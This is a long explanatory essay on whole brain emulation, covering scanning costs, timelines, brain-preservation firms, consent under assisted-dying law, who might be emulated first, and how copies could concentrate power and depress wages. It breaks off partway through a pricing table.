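# Whose minds would be emulated first, and how early brain emulation could concentrate power

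## What a brain emulation is and what the first one would require

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that simulates a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Some writers call it an upload or an em. Nobody has made one of a human, or a faithful one of any animal. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published a technical roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. Since then, neuroscientists have worked on parts of the problem, while economists and philosophers have asked what would follow if it succeeded. Much of their argument concerns power. The first emulation would be very expensive, but because it would be a computer file, whoever held it could run many copies of one skilled or loyal person.

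*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), defines an emulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, and does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs, by whatever means. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can copy the writer's style and opinions because those are in the text, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory in the copied structure of the brain, or report that there was none.

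An emulation's fidelity usually means how closely it matches its original, the biological person whose brain it copies. This includes both what the emulation does in the next minute and how it learns and changes over months.

Building an emulation requires scanning a single brain to record its wiring and chemistry, including which neurons connect and how strongly. It also requires learning the rules by which neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience. In terms of an artificial neural network, the scan supplies the weights, and the rules supply the code that runs and updates them. Emulating a particular person takes both, because a scan cannot be run without the rules, and the rules alone would give only a generic brain. Each new person needs a new scan, but scientists may have to work out the rules only once, or nearly so, if most of what distinguishes one person from another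 lies in the wiring.

### Scanning a brain

Neuroscientists already scan small pieces of brain. Scanning a whole human brain would mean repeating this for about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each.

Technicians first fix the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure. For electron microscopy, they set it in resin, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph every section. For expansion microscopy, they embed it in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue to sixteen or more times its original width, so that a light microscope can pick out details that were too small to see before. They also stain it with antibodies that attach to particular proteins. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct errors such as two neurons joined into one or a branch cut short.

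Correction has been the slowest step. In a 2024 study of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, so the plan depends on automation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest software has cut key error rates at least tenfold.

An electron microscope shows shapes, and receptor proteins with quite different effects can look the same in its images. Expansion microscopy can label four to six proteins in one pass and perhaps twenty over several rounds, though each added round takes more time and money. If a team discovered after a scan that its model needed a protein nobody had stained for, it could not stain the same brain again, because the scan would have destroyed it. This is a strong reason to scan several mouse brains before a human one.

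Emulation requires a scan that resolves features about 15 nanometres across, and every practical way of making one destroys the brain. The finest magnetic resonance imaging of a living brain works in cubes about 100 micrometres wide, each of which would hold some 300 billion cubes of the required size. Light microscopes can resolve about one micrometre in living tissue, but only to a depth of a millimetre or so, because tissue scatters light. X-ray microscopy can image thicker pieces without slicing them, but the tissue is still dead and preserved, and at the finest resolutions researchers have imaged only samples tens of micrometres across.

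In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes two alternatives: replacing neurons one at a time with tiny devices, and using a noninvasive scanner that leaves the person alive alongside the copy. He wrote that no such scanner was on the horizon, and that is still true in 2026. Unless that changes, the person being emulated will be dead before the emulation first runs.

### How much a human scan would cost

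A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by roughly 170 trillion synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of the whole brain at ten-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), though compression might reduce this by a factor of up to 128.

By a 2026 estimate, modern multi-beam electron microscopes would need about 80 machine-years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take roughly 190,000 machine-years. Each machine costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and the total cost would be around $100 billion.

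Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper, but the low figure depends on equipment nobody has built. The leading method for dense wiring took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre on a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres in a year, and a human brain would take some 900,000 microscope-years. Faster microscopes already collect data 56 times as quickly, but at a resolution too coarse for tracing wiring. If someone combined their speed with the finer resolution, the requirement would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would then take 16,000 microscopes, at a cost of around $4 billion, with one to two thousand people preparing the tissue.

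Zanichelli and colleagues put the price per neuron at about $16,500 for the first worm wiring diagram and about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The short summary issued with their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), uses a budget of $100 billion for a human wiring diagram, which requires a price close to $1 per neuron. Its trend line reaches that price around 2030. That date looks optimistic for human brains, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish, and harder to trace.

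### Learning the rules

A scan records the brain at one moment after death. Data on how neurons behave has to come from living tissue, where measurements are much less complete. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once. The nearest cases are larval zebrafish, at about 80% of the brain, and the worm, at about half of its neurons. In mice the record is about a million neurons, some 1% of the brain. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues similarly see measuring one person's brain as a bigger obstacle than computing power, according to an account of their review in The Brighter Side of News, *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

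The slower a brain process is, the less anyone knows about the rules it follows. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and the equations for this are decades old and well tested. Synapses strengthen or weaken for a second or so after use, and more lastingly over minutes to hours. Over days and weeks, the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. The slow processes are less understood partly because the microscopes that can resolve a synapse work only on dead tissue, so nobody can follow the same synapse in detail from one day to the next.

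Researchers could fill the gap by growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them, preserving them at set times and measuring what had changed. Each batch takes one to three months to mature, and each measurement might cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost around $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, which is more than the cheaper scan. Nobody knows which of these two numbers of measurements is closer to what would be needed.

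Most brain models leave out the slow rules and keep the strength of every connection fixed. A human model built that way might respond plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not remember a conversation, learn a job or change its mind in any lasting way, so it would not yet be a working person. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by how long they can keep learning, from not at all, through seconds and days, to years. An emulated employee or official would have to be near the top of that scale.

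If the slow rules are included but slightly wrong, an emulation might begin as a recognisable person and drift over weeks into someone with different judgement. In living people, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, some antidepressants alter emotional responses, and lost sleep disrupts the storage of what was learned that day, all through small changes to brain chemistry. Errors of similar size could cause the drift. Testing for it is slow, because a fault that takes three months to appear can only be found by running the emulation for three months of its own time. There would also be no living original to compare it with.

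### Where the work stands

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and its wiring diagram dates from 1986. Researchers now have about ten such diagrams from different worms but still lack a faithful emulation. The recent BAAIWorm model reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl and some simple sensing, but its synapses do not change and it cannot learn. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment that partly explains why the worm has been hard to emulate. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one by one and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

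Brain mapping is most active in fruit flies. A 2024 map of one female brain covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Google researchers Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. They call it the largest so far by number of neurons.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a running model in 2024. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains which parts of the model were measured and which were assumed. The layout and the number of contacts were measured. Software predicted the chemical type of each synapse, and every neuron has the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure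 these cell by cell. The model still predicted which neurons drive feeding, and tests on live flies confirmed some of its predictions.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had uploaded a fruit fly, and released a video of a simulated fly walking to food, cleaning itself and eating. The Decoder reported the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model to published models of the fly's vision and body. A few brain outputs steer the body, with strengths the team partly chose by hand, and separately trained controllers turn those signals into leg movements. Vision has little effect on what the simulated fly does, and learning, plasticity and hormones are largely missing. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes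 brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

In *The digital sphinx*, neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded by connecting the wiring of the worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body through a trainable network. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the combination to walk. Lifelike walking is therefore weak evidence that the brain model inside is correct. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* agreed, and noted that Eon's claim had come without a paper, preprint or code. The reviewer also criticised the experiment for lacking controls, such as a run with the worm's wiring shuffled.

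*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) does include that control, on a fly. Its network of 172,433 neurons ran inside a simulated body, and nothing was trained. Fixed rules turned smells and approaching objects into sensory input, and the firing of motor neurons into leg movements. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas, compared with 18% when the network was rewired but each neuron kept its number of connections, and 2% when the same leg commands were replayed without any sensing. In a fly, then, the specific wiring does account for a good part of this behaviour.

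The study's failures are just as useful. Of 15 known pathways that the team tested outside the body, seven met every criterion. One escape pathway failed until the team added an electrical connection by hand, because the wiring map omits such connections. A smell activated 68% of a group of memory cells, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, until the team weakened one class of synapse. The simulated fly learned to avoid an odour, but the team supplied the learning rule.

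Work on mammals is far behind. In mice, the largest densely mapped volume is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, and current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain. The Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, describes mouse models that cover single regions, such as a 230,000-neuron column of visual cortex. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and experts have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Supercomputers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and wiring that wasn't copied from any person's brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford researchers plan to train a model of the human brain on data to be collected over five years. A model that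 learns to match such data would be only a simulation unless its inner workings also matched the brain's.

### When a human emulation could arrive

Maximilian Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, has given the most specific forecast. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He is very uncertain about these estimates. Costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the first human emulation might not come until sometime between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

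In May 2026, the Allen Institute likewise put human emulation a few decades away and expected full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years. These forecasts have little bearing on when an emulated person could work and learn for months. Schons appears to have in mind something closer to a general human brain model without long-term learning. A copy of a specific person that keeps its judgement over a year should be harder and come later, and nobody has published a well-grounded date for it.

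More funding could bring these dates forward. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a fly-sized project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and says that everyone working specifically on brain emulation would fit into one workshop room. Highly capable AI could speed up the tracing of neurons and the design of experiments, but Schons doubts that it would shorten the whole schedule, because much of the work is physical. Even with excellent AI, cultured neurons need months to mature, a team would want at least one complete mouse test, and a human scan would itself take months. Six months in total would be very fast, and more than a year is more likely.

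### What software minds could do that people cannot

A working emulation could be copied, which is the most important ability it would gain from being software. At about 100 bits per synapse, the essential contents of a human brain scan come to roughly two petabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of the raw images. Storing them costs about $40,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Every copy would start with the same memories, skills and loyalties.

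An operator, meaning whoever controls the computers, could also pause an emulation, and no time would pass for it. The operator could store a saved state and restart the emulation from it any number of times. An emulation saved while rested and willing to work could begin every task in that condition. If a copy went wrong or learned something inconvenient, the operator could delete it and go back to the saved state. Chalmers also points out that scanning and activation need not happen together, so a holder could keep a scan for years before running it.

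An emulation's speed would depend on its hardware. Rough calculations suggest it could run at up to about five times human speed on 2026-style chips and networks, and it could always be run more slowly. Each running copy would need a very large computer, which would be a continuing cost separate from that of the scan.

Emulating a second person requires scanning a second brain, which could take a thousand or more technicians another year, even with the microscopes already paid for. Making another copy of the first person takes a two-petabyte transfer and a computer to run it on.

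## Who would be scanned first, and who would control the scan

Because one scan could supply any number of copies, a great deal would depend on whose brain is scanned first and who keeps the file. The person emulated might not be the one who gains, because four different parties could hold the roles of original, funder, holder and operator. The original is the person whose brain is scanned, and the funder pays for the scan. The holder controls the emulation file and decides whether to copy it, and the operator controls the computers on which it runs.

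Suppose a woman with terminal cancer agrees to a scan, and a company pays the several billion dollars it costs. Her contract gives the company the resulting file. The company rents machines in another firm's data centre and sets a thousand copies of her to work as engineers. She has no control over them. The company decides how many copies run, what they do and which saved state they start from, and the data centre's owner can switch them all off. The copies could refuse to work, which would give them some leverage. But the company could then restart them from the saved state and ask differently, and no copy would remember having refused.

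In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined a much better position for the person scanned. In his example, a contract lawyer who is already an emulation considers making another copy of herself. A lender pays for the new copy's computer, and the copy repays the loan from its wages. The lawyer controls her own scan, and the lender has a claim only on the copy's income. This arrangement depends on courts letting emulations own property and sign contracts, which a company that had spent billions on a scan would have reason to oppose. Hanson thought it would be especially unwise to treat emulations as property, because segregated groups tend to rebel.

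### Two precedents

The largest map of human brain tissue comes from a woman who had surgery. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes her as a 45-year-old with epilepsy. To reach the diseased area, the surgeon had to remove a piece of overlying cortex, which hospitals normally discard. The surgeon quickly preserved the piece and later shared it with scientists, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*. Permission to study tissue left over from surgery is far narrower than permission to build a working copy of the patient. The difference hardly matters for a cubic millimetre of cortex, because nobody could rebuild a person from it, but it would matter a great deal for a whole brain.

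No one has exclusive control of this scan. Google and a Harvard laboratory put the data online in 2021, as Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) announced. Any researcher can study the images or apply to help correct the tracing of the neurons. If a team published a complete scan of a human brain on the same terms, anyone with enough computers could hold and run an emulation of that person.

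A second, more commercial case is Nectome, a start-up that preserves brains. In early 2018 its founders waited several weeks in Portland, Oregon, to buy a freshly dead body. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal* reports that they obtained the corpse of an elderly woman through a firm that arranges body donations, and began preserving her brain two and a half hours after her death. That firm's founder would not disclose her age, the cause of death or the price. Someone who leaves her body to science probably expects it to be used to teach medical students or study disease, but Nectome was testing a product for people who hope to live again.

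### The candidates

Writers on emulation have suggested several kinds of people who might be scanned first, and a few more are easy to imagine. These candidates differ in who would pay for the scan, who would end up with the resulting file, and how much evidence there is that anyone would choose them.

| Candidate | Who would pay for the scan | Likely holder | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved or terminally ill volunteers | A later company, charity or state | The scan's funder, unless the body's custodian bargains for a say | Firms sell preservation, and hundreds of bodies or brains are in storage |
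| Workers at the peak of their careers | Investors who expect income from copies | The investors, or the emulation itself under a loan | Economic argument only |
| Wealthy people buying survival | The original | A trust or company of the original's choosing | Deposits for preservation |
| The project's own researchers | Their employer | Their employer | Interest in preservation among people close to the field |
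| Soldiers and officials | A government | The same government | None beyond state funding of brain mapping |
| A generic brain | Research agencies, charities, technology firms | The team that builds it, or its funder | Most present research points this way |

### Preserved volunteers

Hanson guessed in 1994 that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, if scientists could more easily get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. Cryonics patients are cooled after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. The guess is reasonable because these people are already legally dead, and many of them would rather run on a computer than stay frozen. Hanson advised them to leave explicit permission.

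The pool of cryonically preserved people is small, and many of them are probably in poor condition. Max Harms, in *Nectome* (2026), counts about 250 people at each of the two largest organisations, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, after some fifty years. He thinks most clients wait more than a day between death and preservation. The brain's smallest blood vessels begin to close within minutes of the heart stopping, and the protective fluid then cannot reach the tissue they feed. Harms gives only a 15% chance that the fluid adequately reaches the most important regions in a typical client. He keeps his Alcor membership for emergencies, but he wants Nectome, which uses a newer method, to succeed, and that may bias his view of the older one.

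Newer firms fix the brain with aldehydes, chemicals that lock its proteins in place. Laboratories do the same before electron microscopy, so a well-fixed brain is close to what a scanning team would need. Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, opened sales in March 2026 with the announcement *Less Dead* (2026). The procedure has to start within twelve minutes of death, so clients plan their deaths, travel to Oregon and use medical aid in dying, in which a doctor prescribes a lethal drug that the patient takes. Nectome plans to store the whole body at −32°C afterwards.

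Harms gives the list price as $250,000. Until the end of April 2026, early buyers could pay $100,000, or buy a $20,000 card that takes 10% off the price at once and nine percentage points more each year, until it covers the whole price after ten years. Buyers can resell either one and can name anyone as the person to preserve, so even at this stage the person who pays need not be the person preserved. Sparks Brain Preservation, also in Oregon, charges $36,000 to $59,000, accepts people who have been dead for days, and has preserved 21 people. Alcor charges about $80,000 for a head and $200,000 for a body, plus membership fees.

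Nectome had no human client when Harms visited in March, and was preparing to preserve its first paying customer's dog. In May, Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) still described people as the next step. Nectome's method won prizes for preserving a rabbit brain and a pig brain, but one reader of Song's announcement pointed out that the company's latest study failed on the first two of its five pigs because the team misplaced the tubes. The pigs were young and healthy, and had not spent an hour dying from a swallowed drug. Harms, who bought two of the discount cards, still expects the company to lose significant parts of many early clients' brains while it learns.

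### Consent to a scan that destroys the brain

A living volunteer would need a lawful way to die at a chosen time. Compassion & Choices (2026), which campaigns for medical aid in dying, counts 13 American states and Washington, D.C., where mentally capable, terminally ill adults can use it. The Hospitalist reports that Oregon and Vermont dropped their residency rules in 2023 and that dozens of people have since travelled there to die. Norman Hardy, a Californian with metastatic prostate cancer, was the first person to be cryonically preserved after an assisted death, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Terminally ill California man is first to undergo cryonic preservation* (2019).

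Under Oregon's assisted-dying law, two doctors must agree that the patient has less than six months to live. The patient asks aloud, asks in writing, normally waits fifteen days, and confirms the request. The patient then mixes and drinks the drug. After the heart stops, a nurse pronounces death, and only then can a preservation team begin to operate.

Doctors are therefore gatekeepers, and many of them seem willing. In a survey described by epocrates, a medical reference service, 58.1% of physicians considered preservation compatible with compassionate care, although only 27.9% found eventual revival plausible and 47.0% found it implausible. But ethicists warn, according to Hoodline, that tying a commercial service to assisted dying could test the intent of Oregon's law. A company that earns $250,000 when a client dies as planned has a financial interest in the client's decision, even if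 it never mentions that interest.

The aid-in-dying laws cover only the death, so what happens to the brain depends on a contract. The client grants Nectome rights to the body, and Nectome passes legal control to a separate non-profit, which looks after the body and invests money for its upkeep. Clients also record their wishes in interviews. They can forbid uploading that destroys the brain, or allow it only after a hundred years or after 1,000 other people have tried it and liked it. They can name countries that their remains must never enter. They can also choose whether to be cremated or stay preserved in someone else's hands if the custodian is about to lose control.

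These are real protections, and Harms finds them more detailed than those of other providers. Song names custody and the method of revival as the most important questions. For anyone worried about power, it also matters how many copies may run, whom they work for, who may delete them, and whether they can refuse. A client could settle these points in the contract now, but decades later a small non-profit would have to enforce them against a holder with far more money.

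The first person to be emulated would also take the greatest risk. Unlike participants in an ordinary experiment, a preserved person cannot withdraw if the method turns out worse than expected. Hanson thought that nearly adequate models with an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. A client could avoid most of this danger by waiting for 1,000 satisfied predecessors, but those people would have to take the risk first.

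In an older statement, the Brain Preservation Foundation, the non-profit that awarded the prizes, asked firms to publish a medical-ethics and legal review of their contracts and consent process before serving the public. It now plans to accredit providers, and Nectome hopes to qualify and preserve its first people in 2026.

### Who would choose among the preserved

A client's fee pays for preservation and storage but is far too small to pay for a scan. Harms estimates that about $30,000 of each fee would go into a fund for the client's long-term care. Even if storage cost nothing and that money grew by 5% a year after inflation, it would take about 240 years to reach $4 billion, the low estimate for scanning one brain with microscopes that nobody has yet built. Somebody else would have to pay for the first scans, and that funder would choose which preserved people to scan and set the terms.

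People who could not afford the fee might go first. Harms writes that people can also enter Nectome's care by donating their bodies for experiments. If someone develops an experimental method of revival, he writes, a volunteer will need to have signed up to go first. That volunteer would have less money and bargaining power than anyone else in storage.

Copies of preserved people might not be very useful as workers. Most clients are old or seriously ill, and illness can alter the fine structure that a scan records. The epilepsy patient's cortex looked normal under a light microscope, yet Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of the disease or of her drugs. Dementia would do much more damage. Skills also go out of date. An engineer who died in 2026 and first ran as an emulation in 2060 would have to relearn the job, and could do so only if the emulation included the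 slow learning rules that scientists understand least. A funder who wanted good workers would do better to scan someone who was still good at a job when the scanner was ready.

### Workers at the peak of their careers

In the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects funders to first scan people at the height of their careers, destroying their brains, and later to scan young people, who learn better. The cost of scanning would be a good reason for this order. A funder that pays billions for a scan needs an original whose copies can earn money at once, but when scans are cheap, it can afford to pick promising beginners and train them.

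A healthy fifty-year-old programmer with a family has a lot to lose from a destructive scan. A company could offer the family money or a share of what the copies earn, but it would still need a legal way to end a healthy person's life, and American aid-in-dying laws do not provide one. The company could look for a country with broader laws, or wait. Hanson puts the most productive age of an emulated worker at fifty or more, and some people in their fifties and sixties develop fatal illnesses while still very good at their jobs. The first skilled worker to be emulated might therefore also be a terminally ill volunteer.

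Funders would consider people's values as well as their skills. Hanson expected lenders to seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. By extreme he mainly means willing to work for very little and to go on valuing life when it is hard. A company that planned to keep the file itself would want similar people, since many copies of a pliable person would be easier to manage. The people best able to bargain for control of their own copies would then be the least likely to receive an offer. This selection could have a lasting effect, because Hanson also thinks that early scans would crowd out later ones.

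Jessica Radley, Nectome's chief executive, told Harms she was keen for businesses to offer preservation as a staff benefit. An employer that paid for it might ask for some rights in return, such as first refusal on any later emulation. For now, though, the case that peak-career workers would be scanned first rests on economic reasoning and the assumption that copies would earn more than they cost to run.

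### Wealthy people buying survival

Some wealthy people have already put money down for preservation. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reported that Nectome had taken more than $200,000 in deposits, including one from Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and now head of OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* (2026), looking back at those reports, puts the waitlist at about 25 people and the refundable deposit at $10,000. Nectome now markets to rich clients and expects to charge some of them millions for extras such as preservation abroad. This is decent evidence that rich people will pay for a chance of revival, but weak evidence that any of them would pay for a scan, which would cost thousands of times as much.

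A billionaire who paid for their own scan could also arrange for a friendly trust to hold it, and would start with more control than any other private candidate. But after the billionaire died, heirs and trustees would take over the money, and the emulation would start up months or decades later on machines that other people control. Courts would have to decide whether it could claim the dead person's property, and the heirs would have a strong reason to argue that it could not.

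Rich clients may also have little use for a large clan, meaning all the copies made from one original. A person buying survival usually wants one life to continue, and a thousand copies would all remember earning the same fortune and might all expect to own it. Some founders might still want copies to run parts of a business they have never trusted to anyone else, and rich founders would not need a lender's approval to make them.

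### The project's own researchers

Researchers on an emulation project would understand better than most volunteers what they were agreeing to. Their colleagues would know them well and could more easily notice if an emulation's judgement had changed. Copies of them could also work on improving emulation. Some writers would choose researchers partly for their character, hoping that trustworthy copies would handle the technology safely.

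Some people near the field take a personal interest in it. MIT Technology Review quoted one supporter who would probably choose to die by Nectome's method if terminally ill. Harms, who works on AI safety, has bought two discount cards. The community is also small, and some people are involved in several parts of it. Song has been involved in preserving human brains and in trying to emulate animal ones. She helped found Eon Systems, the start-up behind the 2026 fruit-fly claim, and still advises it. The companies are separate, and neither has published a plan to emulate a client or an employee.

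If a leading researcher were scanned, the project would lose that person's expertise just when the first emulation began to go wrong. A retired or dying colleague would be a more sensible choice. Consent would also be difficult, because the employer would be asking its own staff and would probably fund the project, hold the scan and run the emulation. A researcher might trust the current management completely, but a new owner could gain control of the scan by buying the company.

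### Soldiers and officials

A government could fill three of the four roles itself by paying for the scan, keeping the file and running it on its own computers. It could also choose an original who already takes its orders. A soldier who volunteers inside a chain of command is less free than a private patient, and the soldier's emulation could not resign. Hanson thought the military consequences fairly modest, and treated them as another form of cheap labour. Soldiers with a recent saved state would not need to fear death, and commanders who lost them would lose equipment but keep the experience. A government might prefer to start with an intelligence analyst or a senior official whose knowledge is hard to replace. No such programme is publicly known, and the idea is conjecture.

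A government could also gain control of a preserved brain or scan without paying for it. Song gives "major government changes" as an example of how a custodian might lose control of a client's body, which is one reason she offers cremation. After bad publicity in 2018, Nectome recruited Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, to form an ethics board. The board's subjects included government demands for preserved memories, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance*. An emulation file would be easier to take than a body, since a thief could copy it without removing the original. Hanson warned that a single stolen copy could become millions of illicit ones, tortured into working as slaves.

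### A model of nobody in particular

Most of the money in brain mapping today comes from organisations that have no plan to emulate anyone's brain. Google works on the human and fly maps. The US National Institutes of Health pays for tools to map a whole mouse brain through its BRAIN CONNECTS programme. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, helped pay for the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, mainly in the hope of improving machine learning. Brain preservation receives much less. Nectome raised about $2 million in early investment and federal grants, and later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, after an independent review of its technique.

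Spending on emulation itself is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and the lowest cost estimate for one human scan equals a century or more of that spending. Only a government, a very large company or an exceptionally rich individual could pay for it. That funder might not be among those who support the work now, and might be less willing to share the results freely.

If research continues along its present lines, the first human model could well be a generic human brain rather than a copy of a particular person. A team might take the wiring from one donor who died of something that spared the brain, and learn how neurons behave from cells grown from other people's tissue. It could fill in damaged regions using another donor's brain tissue, then adjust the model until its activity resembled recordings from living volunteers. A generic brain is also an easier goal, because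 the team would not have to show that the model had kept one person's memories and judgement.

The team could not just average many brains. Researchers can match almost every neuron in one worm with its counterpart in another, but human cortex has no such one-to-one matching. Averaging the wiring of ten people would therefore keep the general layout and lose what each person had learned, including language and job skills. A generic model might need years of something like childhood before it could do useful work, and nobody knows whether a brain built this way could learn normally. At first, its copies would be worth much less than copies of an experienced lawyer.

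The holder of a model pieced together from several donors would meet less resistance, however. Each donor would have agreed to supply a part, and none could claim the whole. Because the model would not copy any one person, there would be no original who had left instructions, and no family would be likely to sue. A laboratory could argue that it had built a research tool and owned it, even if the tool could suffer. The laboratory could then decide what the model learned and whom it was taught to obey.

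A generic model would also make it cheaper to emulate a named person, which would then need little beyond a new scan. If preservation firms have done what they promise, they may have well-fixed brains in storage by then, some with written permission for uploading. A funder could pick one of those without waiting for anyone to die.

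## How a few early scans could fill the labour market

Whoever holds the first good emulation will have to decide how many copies to run. Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that competition would keep raising that number until each copy earned little more than the cost of renting its computer. Few humans could then live on their wages, and copies of a small number of originals would do most of the world's paid work.

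### Why copying would push wages down

Hanson gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to allow another copy of herself. He supposes that she doesn't care how many copies of her exist, but will still agree to one if she thinks its life would be worth living. That depends on whether its earnings would cover a computer, power and some minimum standard of comfort. As long as lawyers earn far more than that, a copy can repay a loan for its computer and still live well, so she will agree. The same reasoning applies to each further copy.

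Each copy adds another lawyer to the market, which slightly lowers the price of legal work. She stops making copies when a copy's income falls to the lowest she would accept for it. Other emulated lawyers may accept less, and the one who accepts the least can keep copying after the rest have stopped. The wage ends up near that person's minimum, and copies of that person make up a large share of all contract lawyers. Many of the original lawyers lose their work, even though more lawyers are employed than before.

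Only a few emulations need to behave like this. Wages would still fall even if most refused to copy themselves, as long as the willing ones were too many to agree to keep wages up.

The argument doesn't depend on emulations owning themselves. Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, listed several legal positions they might hold: illegal workers, property, free tenants whom a landlord can evict for not paying, or free debtors whose lender can repossess the computer. He thought his conclusions would be much the same in each case. A company that held an emulation's file would make another copy whenever the copy's work would sell for more than its hardware cost. It wouldn't need to offer an income the copy found acceptable, so competition among several companies could push the price of the work down to the hardware cost.

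Hanson expects a similar result to take longer for emulations that can refuse. Few people who would make productive emulations would work for bare subsistence today. But a new copy starts with exactly its predecessor's values, and emulations that agree to copy at low wages leave more copies than those that don't. After enough rounds of copying, most of the workforce would find a hard life worth having. Hanson doesn't think they would become as poor as possible, because some comfort and rest would improve their work enough to justify the expense, but he expects spending beyond that to disappear.

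Copies of one scan could also work outside the original person's profession. Suppose accountants earn more than an emulated lawyer's minimum, even after the cost of retraining. A lender could pay to train one copy as an accountant, then pay to make many copies of it. The clan would pay for each course only once, whereas a human profession has to train each member separately. This would only work if emulations could learn over months and years.

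Hanson expects emulations to face some obstacles at first. Those without good bodies would do badly at physical work, so he thinks janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. People learn most of a job from their colleagues, and the first emulations would have mostly human colleagues working at human speed. A large family of copies would also think alike, which is a handicap where employers want originality but may help in a field like contract law, where clients value a known standard of work.

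In the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, Hanson supposes that teams have scanned 1,000 people whose emulations compete for jobs, and have found 1,000 useful tweaks, or small adjustments to an emulated mind. Almost all wages would then be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and its supporting utilities. If that cost were $5 an hour, most wages would be no more than about $20 an hour.

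Scanning 1,000 people could take a long time. Even the cheapest plan, a $4 billion facility with 16,000 microscopes, would scan only one brain a year. A hundred such facilities would take ten years and need something like $400 billion of equipment. Investors might well provide that money if copies were earning enough, but manufacturers would still have to build 1.6 million microscopes. Until many more scans existed, the first few holders of scans would face little competition.

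### What a second holder does to the profit

The profit from an emulation depends heavily on how many competitors hold similar ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that only one company holds an emulation of a good programmer, and that human programmers of the same ability cost $50 an hour. Each copy runs at human speed, is paid no wages, and uses $5 of computer time an hour, though real running costs could be very different. The company runs 100,000 copies for 2,000 hours a year each, which is too few to change the market wage. Clients pay $10 billion a year, the computers cost $1 billion, and the company keeps $9 billion, enough to recover the cost of a $4 billion scan in a little over five months.

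Then a second company obtains an equally good emulation, either by scanning another programmer or by stealing the first company's file. If the two companies share the work at $50 an hour, each earns $4.5 billion. But if one of them charges $49 and can rent enough computers to serve everyone, it takes all the work and earns $8.8 billion. The other company then has to cut its price too, and each cut gives its rival the same reason to go lower.

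| Price per hour | Combined profit on 100,000 copies | Each company's half |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $9 billion | $4.5 billion |
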